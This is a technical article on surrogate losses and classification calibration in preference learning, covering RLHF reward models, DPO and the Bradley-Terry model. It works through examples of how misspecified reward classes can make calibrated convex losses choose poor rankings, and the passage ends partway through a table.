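# Surrogate losses and classification calibration when reward models are misspecified

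## Learning a reward from comparisons, and three ways the model can fit the data

Preference learning fits a model to comparisons in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use these comparisons to steer a pretrained large language model towards answers people want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model, a function that gives every response a number, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fits the language model, also called the policy, directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

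In either method, developers want to minimize the share of pairs that the model ranks wrongly, but they actually minimize a smoother quantity called a surrogate loss. A large body of statistical theory explains why this substitution works when the model can represent any function. Real models can represent only some functions, and a model is misspecified if none of the functions it can represent matches the true pattern of preferences.

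### One label per pair

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a data point as a prompt x, two responses y and y′, and a label that is +1 if the annotator preferred y and −1 if the annotator preferred y′. The label is random because people disagree. The preference probability η is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y, so each label is +1 with probability η.

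A reward function r gives each response a score. The score difference r(x, y) − r(x, y′) is positive when the model predicts that y wins and negative when it predicts y′. The 0-1 pairwise loss is 1 if that sign disagrees with the label and 0 if it agrees, and its average is the pairwise error. On a given pair, predicting y costs 1 − η on average and predicting y′ costs η, so the best any model can do is side with the majority. If 70% of annotators prefer y, a perfect ranker still disagrees with 30% of the labels. (Conventions for a difference of exactly zero vary. Wills and colleagues give half credit, while Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, count it as a vote for the first response.)

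Nobody trains a network on the 0-1 loss directly, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere and so gives gradient descent no direction to follow. A small change in the parameters changes every score difference a little, but unless one of them is exactly zero, no sign flips and the loss stays the same. Cheng and Duchi (2025) conclude in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* that this flatness rules out practical first-order optimization. Other algorithms do not solve the problem in general, because even finding the best linear classifier is NP-hard when no linear classifier is perfect, as Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) recall in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*.

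### The usual stand-ins

A surrogate loss is a function φ(u), where u is the label times the score difference. This product, often called the margin, is positive when the model ranks the pair as the annotator did, and its size measures how decisively the model ranks the pair. The table gives the standard convex choices of φ and their values for a pair the model ranks correctly (u = 3) and one it ranks incorrectly (u = −3).

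| Loss | φ(u) | u = 3 | u = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1, for comparison | 1 if u < 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e⁻ᵘ) | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | 0 | 4 |
| Squared | (1 − u)² | 4 | 16 |
| Exponential | e⁻ᵘ | 0.05 | 20.09 |

The hinge loss comes from support vector machines and the exponential loss from the boosting algorithm AdaBoost. Preference optimization has adopted most of the listed losses. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO and two competing methods, IPO and SLiC, belong to one family and differ in the convex function they apply. Mohri and Zhong match IPO with a squared loss and SLiC with a hinge loss.

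All four functions slope downwards at zero, so a small step from there towards the annotator's choice lowers each loss. The functions differ more at margins further from zero. The exponential loss is about twenty times the 0-1 loss for the badly wrong pair, and the squared loss is 4 for a pair that the model ranks correctly, only because the margin exceeds 1.

A convex loss makes optimization easy when the score is linear in the parameters, because the total loss is then convex in the parameters and every local minimum is global. Ben-David and colleagues point out that linear predictors (possibly over fixed features) are essentially the only case where this holds. For a neural network, the loss is convex in the score difference but not in the weights.

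### The Bradley-Terry model and DPO

Reward modelling arrived at the logistic loss through a model of annotators. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a scalar score and that

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equivalently, the log-odds of the preference, log(η/(1 − η)), equal the score difference. A difference of 1 means that 73% of annotators prefer y, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves these percentages unchanged, because they depend only on score differences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this model as the canonical basis for a reward model.

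We can fit the model by maximum likelihood. Let d be the score difference. The label +1 has probability σ(d), and the label −1 has probability 1 − σ(d) = σ(−d). If u is the label times d, the probability is σ(u) in both cases. The negative log-likelihood of one comparison is then −log σ(u) = log(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which is the logistic loss.

DPO minimizes the same function. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the second stage of RLHF, which maximizes expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy π has moved from a fixed reference policy π_ref. The best policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

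r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x.

The last term cancels in the score difference, so DPO is logistic regression on comparisons, with β times the log-ratio of policy to reference policy as the score. Wills and colleagues stress that a correct sign in DPO means training has raised the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's above its value under the reference policy. The policy may still produce the preferred response less often than the other.

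### Risk, and the baseline for excess risk

The risk of a reward function is its expected loss over random pairs and labels, or its average loss with unlimited data. The risk under the 0-1 loss is the pairwise error, and each surrogate loss has its own risk. The hypothesis class is the set of reward functions, or policies, that training can choose from, such as all those a network can represent with different weights.

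Excess risk is the risk of the chosen function minus the lowest attainable risk, which depends on whether the comparison is with all functions or only those in the model's class. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, split the excess over all functions into two parts. The estimation term is the gap in risk between the chosen function and the best one in the class, and the approximation term is the gap between the best one in the class and the best function of any kind. No choice of loss can reduce the approximation term, because it is determined by the class and the data. A fair test of a surrogate in a restricted class is therefore whether it brings the estimation term, measured in 0-1 loss, to zero.

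### Three cases

A simple example has one prompt, three responses a, b and c, and a reward class with a single parameter θ that gives them the scores θ, 0 and −θ. The gap between a and b therefore always equals the gap between b and c. Up to relabelling and the scale β, this is the DPO class used for the main counterexample in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), where the policy has probabilities proportional to e^θ, 1 and e^(−θ).

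**Well specified.** Suppose 73% of annotators prefer a to b, 73% prefer b to c, and 88% prefer a to c. The log-odds are 1, 1 and 2, and θ = 1 reproduces them exactly. The expected logistic loss on any single pair is lowest when the score difference equals the log-odds, so θ = 1 is best on every pair at once. This definition of "well specified" is specific to the logistic loss. Bartlett and colleagues calculate that the best score difference for the exponential loss is half the log-odds, which here means θ = ½, a value that is also in the class.

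**Optimally predictable.** Now let the shares be 90% for a over b, 60% for b over c and 93% for a over c. The log-odds are about 2.2, 0.4 and 2.6. A scalar reward can reproduce them, but not one with equal gaps. Still, every positive θ ranks all three pairs as the majority does. Cheng and Duchi call this situation optimally predictable, meaning that the class contains a perfect ranker but need not contain the right probabilities. If the three pairs are equally frequent, minimizing the logistic loss gives θ ≈ 1.19, which predicts 77% for both a over b and b over c. These probabilities are wrong, but the ranking is right because it depends only on the sign of θ, the model's single parameter. For larger classes, the definition alone does not guarantee that minimizing the loss gives the right ranking.

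**Agnostic.** In the last case, the responses have the true rewards that Gopalan and colleagues chose, which are 1 for a, 0 for b and 2 for c, and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The majority order is c, a, b. A positive θ ranks the responses a, b, c and a negative θ ranks them c, b, a, so no member of the class ranks every pair correctly. With equally frequent pairs, a negative θ disagrees with 37% of labels, a positive θ with 63%, and an unrestricted ranker with 22%. A negative θ is therefore the best in the class, with no excess error relative to the class and about 15 percentage points relative to all functions.

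The best sign of θ also depends on which pairs the annotators see. Suppose 60% of the comparisons are between a and b, and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs. A positive θ then has the lower pairwise error, 48% against 52%, but all four convex losses in the table are minimized at a negative θ. Near θ = 0, each pair's effect on a convex loss is proportional to its frequency, the size of its majority, and how fast its score difference changes with θ. The difference between a and c changes twice as fast as the others, so that pair counts double, whereas the 0-1 loss depends only on the signs of the differences. The 0-1 loss and the convex losses favor opposite signs of θ when the share of a–b comparisons is between roughly 57% and 65%.

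Gopalan and colleagues push that share much higher. DPO then raises the probability of a, lowers the probability of the best response, c, and ends with a lower average reward than the policy it started from. This failure of DPO comes from the combination of the narrow class and the lopsided sampling, not from the surrogate, since minimizing the 0-1 loss on the same comparisons would also have chosen a positive θ.

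Papers use different names for these cases. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov, 2021) calls a class misspecified only if its lowest 0-1 risk exceeds the unrestricted minimum, which is the agnostic case. Gopalan and colleagues use the word whenever the true reward lies outside the class, even if the class contains a perfect ranker. The broader usage is more convenient here, so "misspecified" will cover both the optimally predictable and the agnostic case. In *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025), the stricter term "realizable" requires a function in the class with zero expected loss, which no reward model can reach while annotators disagree.

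### Where misspecification comes from

The most obvious source is a limited model class. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so Gopalan and colleagues expect the true reward to generally lie outside DPO's class. Sometimes the limit is deliberate. Kitagawa and colleagues study rules that must be monotone, interpretable or fair. These constraints are unrelated to how the data arose, so there is no reason to expect the best rule to satisfy them. A limited class can produce either the optimally predictable or the agnostic case, as the toy class did.

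Some preferences cannot be reproduced by any scalar score, however large the network. The score gap from a to b plus the gap from b to c must equal the gap from a to c. If 60% of annotators prefer a to b and 60% prefer b to c, the Bradley-Terry model therefore implies that 69% prefer a to c. If the true figure is also 60%, the majority preferences are still consistent and a reward can rank every pair correctly, but no reward can match all three probabilities. If the majority preferences form a cycle, with a over b, b over c and c over a, no reward can rank every pair correctly, so every class of reward functions is in the agnostic case.

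The link function, the curve that turns a score difference into a probability, may also be wrong. Kallus (2025) warns in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that assuming a logistic curve when the true one has another shape can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy. A wrong link does less harm when the reward is used only for ranking. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) assumes only that annotators agree with the true utility half the time when two responses have equal utility, and more often as the gap widens. It argues that a reward correct up to a monotone transformation is enough for choosing among responses. So if only the link is wrong, a class that contains the true reward is still at least optimally predictable.

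Label noise can have much the same effect. Suppose annotators in the well-specified example mislabel a random 10% of pairs. The shares fall from 73% to 68% and from 88% to 80%, and the log-odds fall from 1, 1 and 2 to about 0.78, 0.78 and 1.42. The first two log-odds no longer sum to the third, so the class is no longer well specified, although every pair keeps the same majority. Noise concentrated on particular pairs is worse, because it can push a preference probability across one half and reverse the majority in the labels.

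Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, fitting a Bradley-Terry model with the logistic loss finds the member of the model class whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Gopalan and colleagues derive the same projection for DPO. But the model with the closest probabilities does not necessarily have few wrong signs, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not fix this.

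Bartlett and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the model be any measurable function. Ben-David and colleagues object that calibration, the property central to that theory, is relevant only if the class contains the best possible predictor. For the reward models and policies that developers train, it is an open question in which of the three cases (well specified, optimally predictable or agnostic) minimizing the surrogate also minimizes the 0-1 loss.

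## What classification calibration guarantees when the model is unrestricted

The classical theory covers unrestricted models, which can assign any score difference to any pair independently of all the others. Such a model is more flexible than a reward model because it does not have to score single responses. Zhang (2004) recounts in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* that, before this theory, researchers mostly regarded a convex surrogate as a computational heuristic for avoiding an NP-hard problem. The heuristic produced good classifiers, and Zhang wanted to know how close they come to the lowest possible error.

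The hinge and exponential losses never fall below the 0-1 loss, so a low surrogate risk guarantees a low error, but this bound is weak. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, 2016) gives the example of a single input, where the lowest hinge risk is twice the lowest error. If annotators split 70 to 30 on a pair, the lowest possible hinge risk is 0.6, so the bound shows only that the model errs at most 60% of the time, while a coin flip errs 50% of the time. The useful results compare excess risks instead.

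### The risk on a single pair

Take one pair with preference probability η and let z be the score difference the model assigns to it. The label is +1 with probability η, which costs φ(z), and −1 otherwise, which costs φ(−z). The average is the conditional surrogate risk:

C_η(z) = η φ(z) + (1 − η) φ(−z).

Let H(η) be the lowest value of C_η(z) over all z, and let H⁻(η) be the lowest value over the z that do not agree with the majority, which are z ≤ 0 when η is above one half and z ≥ 0 when it is below. Bartlett and colleagues call φ classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) > H(η) for every η other than one half. In other words, forcing the score difference z to be zero or have the wrong sign always raises the lowest achievable expected loss.

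For the exponential loss and a pair with a 70–30 preference split, the score difference z that minimizes the risk is half the log-odds, about 0.42, and the minimum risk is 2√(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.917. If z is zero or has the wrong sign, the lowest possible risk is 1, reached at z = 0. Such a score difference therefore raises the risk by at least 0.083 above the minimum. The corresponding increase is positive for every preference probability η except one half.

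### A test for convex losses

Calibration is much quicker to check for convex losses. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex φ is calibrated if and only if its derivative at zero exists and is negative. It is enough to consider η above one half, because swapping the two responses turns η into 1 − η and z into −z.

Suppose first that φ is differentiable at 0 with a negative slope. The slope of C_η at z = 0 is ηφ′(0) − (1 − η)φ′(0) = (2η − 1)φ′(0), which is negative. Since C_η is convex, it lies on or above its downward-sloping tangent at 0. Every negative z therefore has a risk of at least C_η(0) = φ(0), so H⁻(η) = φ(0). A small step to the right of 0 lowers the risk, so H(η) is strictly smaller than H⁻(η), and φ is calibrated.

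Suppose φ has a kink at 0, with slope a just to the right and a smaller slope b just to the left. As z rises from 0, φ(z) changes at rate a and φ(−z) at rate −b, so C_η changes at rate ηa − (1 − η)b. This rate is (a − b)/2 > 0 at η = ½, and it stays positive for η slightly above ½. Because C_η is convex, it then keeps rising, so no positive z has a lower risk than z = 0. Restricting z to the wrong sign therefore does not raise the minimum risk on such a pair, and φ is not calibrated. The same happens without a kink if φ′(0) is zero or positive, because (2η − 1)φ′(0) is then not negative. This completes the proof.

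The logistic, hinge, squared and exponential losses all meet this condition, with slopes at zero of −½, −1, −2 and −1. The hinge loss has its kink at a margin of 1, where it doesn't affect calibration. Bartlett and colleagues construct a loss that fails the condition, equal to e⁻²ᵘ for negative margins and e⁻ᵘ for positive ones. It is strictly convex, always decreasing and never below the 0-1 loss. Yet for every η between one third and two thirds, the conditional risk is lowest at z = 0, so even with unlimited data, a model trained on this loss would assign equal scores to both items in a 60–40 pair.

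### From excess surrogate risk to excess error

Calibration as defined so far is a yes-or-no property of the loss on one pair. To turn it into a bound on the pairwise error, let θ = |2η − 1| be the size of the majority's lead, which is 0.4 for a 70–30 pair. Ranking that pair against the majority raises the expected 0-1 loss by exactly θ. It raises the expected surrogate loss by at least

ψ(θ) = H⁻((1 + θ)/2) − H((1 + θ)/2).

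This function is the ψ-transform of the loss. For a convex calibrated loss, the proof above gives H⁻ = φ(0), so ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2). This ψ is convex because H is a minimum of functions linear in η, which makes H concave. For other losses the difference may not be convex, so Bartlett and colleagues define ψ as the largest convex function below it.

Write R(f) for the pairwise error of a model f, R_φ(f) for its surrogate risk, and R* and R*_φ for the lowest values that any function attains. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is

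ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R*_φ.

The proof takes four steps.

1. The excess error R(f) − R* is the average, over all pairs, of θ on the pairs that f ranks wrongly and 0 on the rest.
2. Since ψ is convex, ψ of this average is at most the average of ψ (Jensen's inequality). Since ψ(0) = 0, only the wrongly ranked pairs contribute, each with ψ(θ).
3. On a wrongly ranked pair, ψ(θ) is at most C_η(z) − H(η), by the definition of ψ. On a correctly ranked pair, C_η(z) − H(η) is at least 0.
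4. The average of C_η(z) − H(η) over all pairs is R_φ(f) − R*_φ.

If φ is calibrated, ψ(θ) is positive for every positive θ, so driving the excess surrogate risk to zero also drives the excess error to zero. If φ is not calibrated, there is a distribution on which the surrogate risk can approach its minimum while the error does not. The inequality is also tight. For any θ, Bartlett and colleagues construct a distribution on two inputs and a function with excess error θ whose excess surrogate risk is arbitrarily close to ψ(θ).

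Zhang had already proved a comparison of this sort for convex losses, and the 2006 theorem extended it to every nonnegative loss. Steinwart (2007) then generalized the idea beyond the 0-1 loss. His calibration function, as Cheng and Duchi present it, is the smallest excess surrogate risk compatible with an excess of at least ε in the target loss, which is whatever loss the user cares about. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) uses this function first to check whether a surrogate is calibrated and then to convert its excess risk into a bound on the target loss.

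### What the bound allows, loss by loss

The table gives ψ for the four convex losses and for two bounded ones. The last column gives the θ for which ψ(θ) = 0.02, which is the largest excess error possible when the excess surrogate risk is 0.02.

| Loss | Best score difference when η > ½ | ψ(θ) | Excess error allowed at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | θ | 0.02 |
| Squared | 2η − 1 | θ² | 0.14 |
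| Exponential | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.20 |
| Logistic | log(η/(1 − η)) | ½[(1 + θ)log(1 + θ) + (1 − θ)log(1 − θ)] | 0.20 |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + eᵘ) | none (the risk falls as z → ∞) | θ/2 | 0.04 |
| Ramp, min(1, max(0, 1 − u)) | any z ≥ 1 | θ | 0.02 |

The logistic entry follows from Zhang's calculation that the lowest conditional risk of the logistic loss is the entropy −η log η − (1 − η)log(1 − η). The ψ for this loss is at least θ²/2, so the excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess logistic risk. If the excess logistic risk is 0.02, the excess error is at most √0.04 = 0.2. Wills and colleagues state the same square-root bound for preference data, where it applies to any function of a prompt and two responses.

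An excess error of 20 percentage points can accompany an excess logistic risk of only 0.02. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 on every pair. The lowest attainable logistic risk is then 0.673. A model that gives every pair a tiny score difference in the wrong direction has a risk of about log 2 = 0.693, which is 0.02 higher, and it disagrees with 60% of the labels instead of 40%. To guarantee an excess error below one percentage point, the excess logistic risk would have to be about 0.00005.

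The last column can't be used to rank the losses, because multiplying a loss by ten multiplies every excess risk by ten without changing which model minimizes the loss. Rescaling doesn't change the shape of ψ near zero, which is linear for the hinge, sigmoid and ramp losses and quadratic for the other three. Halving the bound on the error requires halving the excess surrogate risk when ψ is linear, and reducing it to a quarter when ψ is quadratic.

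### Fewer close calls, better bounds

The square root comes from pairs on which annotators are nearly evenly split. Misranking such a pair adds θ to the error, but with a quadratic ψ it can add as little as about θ² to the surrogate risk, which is far smaller when θ is small. A model can therefore misrank many of these pairs while barely raising its surrogate risk.

The bound becomes linear if no pair is close to evenly split. Suppose the majority is at least 75% on every pair, so that θ is at least 0.5. Since ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, the ratio ψ(θ)/θ never decreases as θ grows, and for the logistic loss it is at least ψ(0.5)/0.5 ≈ 0.26. The excess logistic risk is then at least 0.26 times the excess error, so if the excess risk is 0.02, the excess error is at most 0.076 instead of 0.2. If the majority is at least 90% on every pair, the limit is 0.043.

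Real data will usually contain some close calls. Bartlett and colleagues limit their number with a condition due to Mammen and Tsybakov, which requires that the share of pairs with η within ε of one half, not counting exact ties, be at most a constant times ε to the power β. In preference data, β depends on how often annotators compare responses of nearly equal quality. Under this condition, for a loss with a quadratic ψ, the excess error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk to the power 1/(2 − α), where α = β/(1 + β). The power is ½ when β = 0 (no restriction) and ⅔ when β = 1, and it approaches 1 as β grows. The developer gets this improvement without changing the training procedure or knowing β.

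This also weakens the apparent case for the hinge loss. Bartlett and colleagues find that flatter losses have a better ψ, but more curved losses allow faster learning from a finite sample. For a strictly convex loss such as the logistic, and under suitable conditions on the class, the excess surrogate risk relative to the best function in the class can fall as fast as 1/n with n comparisons, whereas the standard argument gives 1/√n. Converting surrogate risk to classification risk then takes a square root, which turns 1/n into 1/√n, so the two effects roughly cancel in the worst case. When close calls are rare, the more curved loss has the better bound.

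### Convexity is not required

The four-step proof does not use the convexity of φ. Convexity makes the loss easier to minimize and calibration easier to check, but a non-convex loss can also be calibrated.

For the sigmoid loss in the table, the conditional risk works out as C_η(z) = η − (2η − 1)σ(z). If η is above one half, the risk falls steadily as z increases and approaches 1 − η without ever reaching it. The best score without the right sign is z = 0, with a risk of ½. The difference is η − ½ = θ/2, which is positive, so the sigmoid loss is calibrated. (Bartlett and colleagues use a version that runs from 0 to 2, for which ψ(θ) = θ.)

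The ramp loss is the hinge loss cut off at 1. When η > 1/2, its lowest conditional risk is 1 − η, reached at any z ≥ 1. Among scores z ≤ 0, the lowest is η, reached at any z ≤ −1. The difference is 2η − 1 = θ, which is positive, so the ramp loss is also calibrated. These two minimum risks are the same as for the 0-1 loss. Calibration therefore gives no statistical reason to prefer convex losses to bounded ones when the model is unrestricted. Whether bounded losses have an advantage in a restricted class is a separate question.

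### Right signs and right probabilities

Classification calibration concerns only the sign of the best score. For some losses, shown in the table, the best score also determines the preference probability, a stronger property that statisticians call (strict) properness. Under the logistic loss the best score is the log-odds, so σ(z) recovers η. The conversion is σ(2z) for the exponential loss and (1 + z)/2 for the squared loss. The hinge loss has no such conversion, because the best score is 1 whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer the first response. Zhang regards this as a significant disadvantage of support vector machines, whose scores are not a reliable measure of confidence.

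With a proper loss, a small excess risk also limits the error in the predicted probabilities. Zhang shows that for the logistic loss, the excess risk is at least twice the mean squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. An excess risk of 0.02 therefore means that the predicted preference probabilities have a root-mean-square error of at most 10 percentage points. Mey and Loog derive conditions under which probabilities estimated by minimizing a surrogate loss converge to the true ones, and the convergence rates for different losses.

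Forecasters use "calibrated" in yet another sense, to mean that, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability occur. This is a property of a set of predictions, whereas classification calibration is a property of a loss. If the two responses in each pair appear in random order, a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated in the forecaster's sense but useless for ranking. A model trained with the hinge loss may rank every pair correctly without producing usable probabilities.

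### The step that needs an unrestricted model

Everything above depends on the fourth step of the proof, which equates R*_φ with the average of H(η) over all pairs. That equality holds if some function, or a sequence of functions, reaches the lowest conditional risk on every pair at once. When the model may be any measurable function, we can choose the best z for each pair separately and combine the choices into one function. In a restricted class the pairs share parameters, and a change that improves the score on one pair may worsen it on another.

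The argument also works for a restricted class that contains the pairwise minimizer, as Zhang points out. For the logistic loss, this is the well-specified case. But each loss has its own minimizer, and a class may contain one and not another. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, 73% of annotators prefer a to b, 73% prefer b to c, and 88% prefer a to c. The score differences that minimize logistic risk are 1, 1 and 2, which a reward model can produce because the first two add up to the third. The best differences are 1, 1 and 1 for the hinge loss, and about 0.46, 0.46 and 0.76 for the squared loss. The first two don't add up to the third in either case, so no reward model, however large, can reach the lowest hinge or squared risk on all three pairs, even though annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

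When the class lacks the minimizer, the inequality still holds but guarantees much less, because the excess surrogate risk on its right-hand side includes an approximation term. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári note that this term can be made small only by choosing a different class.

The earlier example, with shares of 90%, 60% and 93% and a reward class that forces equal gaps, shows how the bound weakens. The best θ, about 1.19, ranks all three pairs correctly, so its excess error is zero. Its excess logistic risk is still about 0.043 because the predicted probabilities are wrong. For that excess risk, the ψ-transform of the logistic loss guarantees only that the excess error is at most 29 percentage points, so the bound does not rule out poor ranking even though this model ranks perfectly.

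Bartlett and colleagues list the approximation error of the class among the issues they do not treat. For a restricted class, even one that contains a perfect ranker, their theorem does not imply that the function in the class with the lowest surrogate risk also has the lowest pairwise error in the class. An example that Zhang uses to criticize maximum likelihood shows why. A coin lands heads 99.9% of the time, and the class contains only two predictions, a 100% chance of heads and a 10% chance. The first is wrong once in a thousand tosses, but its expected logistic loss is infinite, so minimizing this calibrated loss selects the second, which predicts tails every time.

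## Why calibrated convex losses can fail in a restricted class

The coin example is extreme, but Ben-David and colleagues give one with an ordinary linear class and finite losses, in which minimizing any calibrated convex loss selects the worse of the two possible rankings. Their example applies directly to a reward model with a single weight.

### One feature, one weight

Suppose a reward model scores each response by w times a single feature, say its length in units of 200 words. In 90% of pairs, the preferred response is 10 words longer than the other, so its feature value is 0.05 higher. In the remaining 10%, the longer response rambles and the preferred one is 200 words shorter, so its feature value is 1 lower. Annotators agree on every pair. The margin is 0.05w on the common pairs and −w on the rare ones.

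A positive w misranks 10% of pairs and a negative w misranks 90%. No w ranks every pair correctly, so this is the agnostic case. The expected logistic loss is

0.9 log(1 + e^(−0.05w)) + 0.1 log(1 + e^w).

This loss is lowest at w ≈ −1.2, where it equals 0.678, compared with 0.693 at w = 0 and 0.733 at w = 1. Training therefore produces a model with 90% error even with unlimited data, although reversing the sign of its only weight would reduce the error to 10%.

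At w = −1.2, the model misranks the common pairs by a score difference of only 0.06, so the loss on each is 0.724, barely more than the 0.693 for a tie. The model ranks the rare pairs correctly by 1.2, which lowers the loss on each from 0.693 to 0.263. The decrease of 0.43 on a tenth of the pairs outweighs the increase of 0.03 on the other nine tenths.

The other convex losses do no better. The best w is −1 for the hinge loss, −0.54 for the squared loss and −0.76 for the exponential loss. To see why, let ν be the share of rare pairs and M the feature difference on the common ones. The expected loss is (1 − ν)φ(Mw) + νφ(−w), and its slope at w = 0 is

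φ′(0) · [(1 − ν)M − ν].

A calibrated convex loss has a negative φ′(0), so the slope of the expected loss at w = 0 is positive whenever M < ν/(1 − ν). Since the expected loss is convex in w, every minimizer is then negative. For example, M = 0.05 is well below the threshold of 0.111 for ν = 0.1.

The expression in brackets is the average feature difference between the preferred response and the other one. In a class with one weight w, minimizing any calibrated convex loss gives w the sign of this average, so the choice of loss affects only the size of w. The 0-1 loss depends only on how many pairs have a positive difference and how many have a negative one.

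The problem persists when reversals become rarer if the common differences shrink too. With ν = 1% and M below 0.0101, the minimizer misranks 99% of pairs, while the best model misranks 1%. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that, for any convex loss, the surrogate minimizer's error can be arbitrarily close to 100%, however small the best linear predictor's error is.

This is consistent with the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. At w = −1.2, the logistic risk exceeds the minimum over all functions by the full 0.678, and for an excess that large the theorem allows an excess error of more than 99 percentage points.

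### When the best model has a clear margin

The best model in the example ranks most pairs correctly by a small amount and gets a few badly wrong. Ben-David and colleagues also ask what a convex loss guarantees when the best predictor has a clearer margin. They study linear predictors, whose score is the product of a weight vector and an input vector of length at most 1. For a reward model, the input is the difference between the two responses' features. (They also allow a constant term, which a reward model could obtain only from an extra feature.)

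They assume that some weight vector of length at most B has a margin of at least 1 on all but a share ν of the pairs. When B is large, the best predictor's successes are small compared with its largest possible mistakes. In the one-feature example, w = 20 gives a margin of exactly 1 on the common pairs, so B = 20 and ν = 10%.

This predictor's score differences never exceed B, so its hinge loss is at most B + 1 on the exceptional pairs and zero on the rest. The lowest hinge risk is therefore at most (B + 1)ν. The hinge loss is never less than the 0-1 loss, so the hinge minimizer's error is also at most (B + 1)ν.

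In the one-feature example this limit is 2.1, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. No convex loss has a guarantee once ν reaches 1/(B + 1), which is about 4.8% for B = 20. Below that point the losses differ. The table gives bounds on the largest error a surrogate minimizer can have. The last column uses extreme values, B = 1,000 and one exceptional pair in 100,000, to show how the losses differ.

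| Loss | Bound on the worst-case error | B = 1,000, ν = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | at most (B + 1)ν | at most 1.0% |
| Any convex loss | at least ν(B + 1)/2, or ½ if smaller | at least 0.5% |
| Squared hinge, max(0, 1 − u)² | at least ν(B − 1)²/128, or ⅛ if smaller | at least 7.8% |
| Exponential | at least ν(e^B − 1)/(2(e² − 1)), or ⅛ if smaller | at least 12.5% |

The hinge loss is thus within a factor of two of the best possible guarantee for a convex loss. Each bound grows with B because the loss on a pair that is wrong by B also grows. Its value is B + 1 for the hinge loss, (B + 1)² for the squared hinge and e^B for the exponential. With B = 20, the exponential bound falls below one eighth only if fewer than about three pairs in a billion are exceptional. The lower bound for the logistic loss grows linearly, like that of the hinge loss. For any strongly convex loss, meaning one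 whose curvature never drops below some positive constant, the bound grows at least quadratically.

For unrestricted models, a loss's extra curvature could speed up learning enough to offset its drawbacks. Ben-David and colleagues find that this benefit disappears in high dimensions, where the squared loss needs about as many samples as the hinge loss and still has the worse dependence on B. These are worst-case comparisons, so the hinge loss may not beat the squared loss on a particular dataset. The hinge guarantee extends to any class with bounded scores, including neural networks.

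### Clean labels, then noisy ones

If ν is zero, some member of the class ranks every pair as labeled, and minimizing a calibrated convex loss works. Scaling up that member's weights scales up every margin by the same factor, so its logistic loss falls towards zero. Every misranked pair has a logistic loss of at least log 2, so a model's error is at most its logistic risk divided by log 2. Driving the risk to zero therefore drives the error to zero.

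Statisticians call this property realizable H-consistency, where H stands for the hypothesis class. Calibration guarantees it when there are two possible outcomes, as in a pairwise comparison, but not when there are more. Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency Versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, prove that Crammer and Singer's multiclass hinge loss has the property for linear scores, although it is not consistent for unrestricted models. A multiclass version of the LogitBoost loss lacks the property. *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* attributes part of the failure to the choice of scoring functions and derives a class of them that restores the property for two other common losses. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) notes that in ordinary classification the property also follows from H-consistency bounds.

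Even with two outcomes, a small amount of label noise can break the guarantee. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, study boosting algorithms, which build a classifier as a weighted vote of simple ones and choose the weights by minimizing a convex loss. Their theorem covers every loss that is convex, smooth and nonincreasing, has a negative slope at zero and approaches zero for large margins, including the logistic and exponential losses. For any such loss and any rate of random label flips below one half, they construct four examples that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but the classifier that minimizes the loss on the noisy labels gets two of them wrong.

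Their construction corresponds to a reward model with two features and two weights. The table lists the difference in each feature between the better and worse responses, where γ is a small number. The last column gives the score differences that minimize the logistic loss when γ = 0.05 and annotators mislabel a random 10% of comparisons.

| Pair | Copies | Feature differences | Score difference after training |
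|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | 1 | (1, 0) | 2.92 |
| Penalizer | 2 | (γ, −γ) | −0.03 |
| Puller | 1 | (γ, 5γ) | 1.03 |

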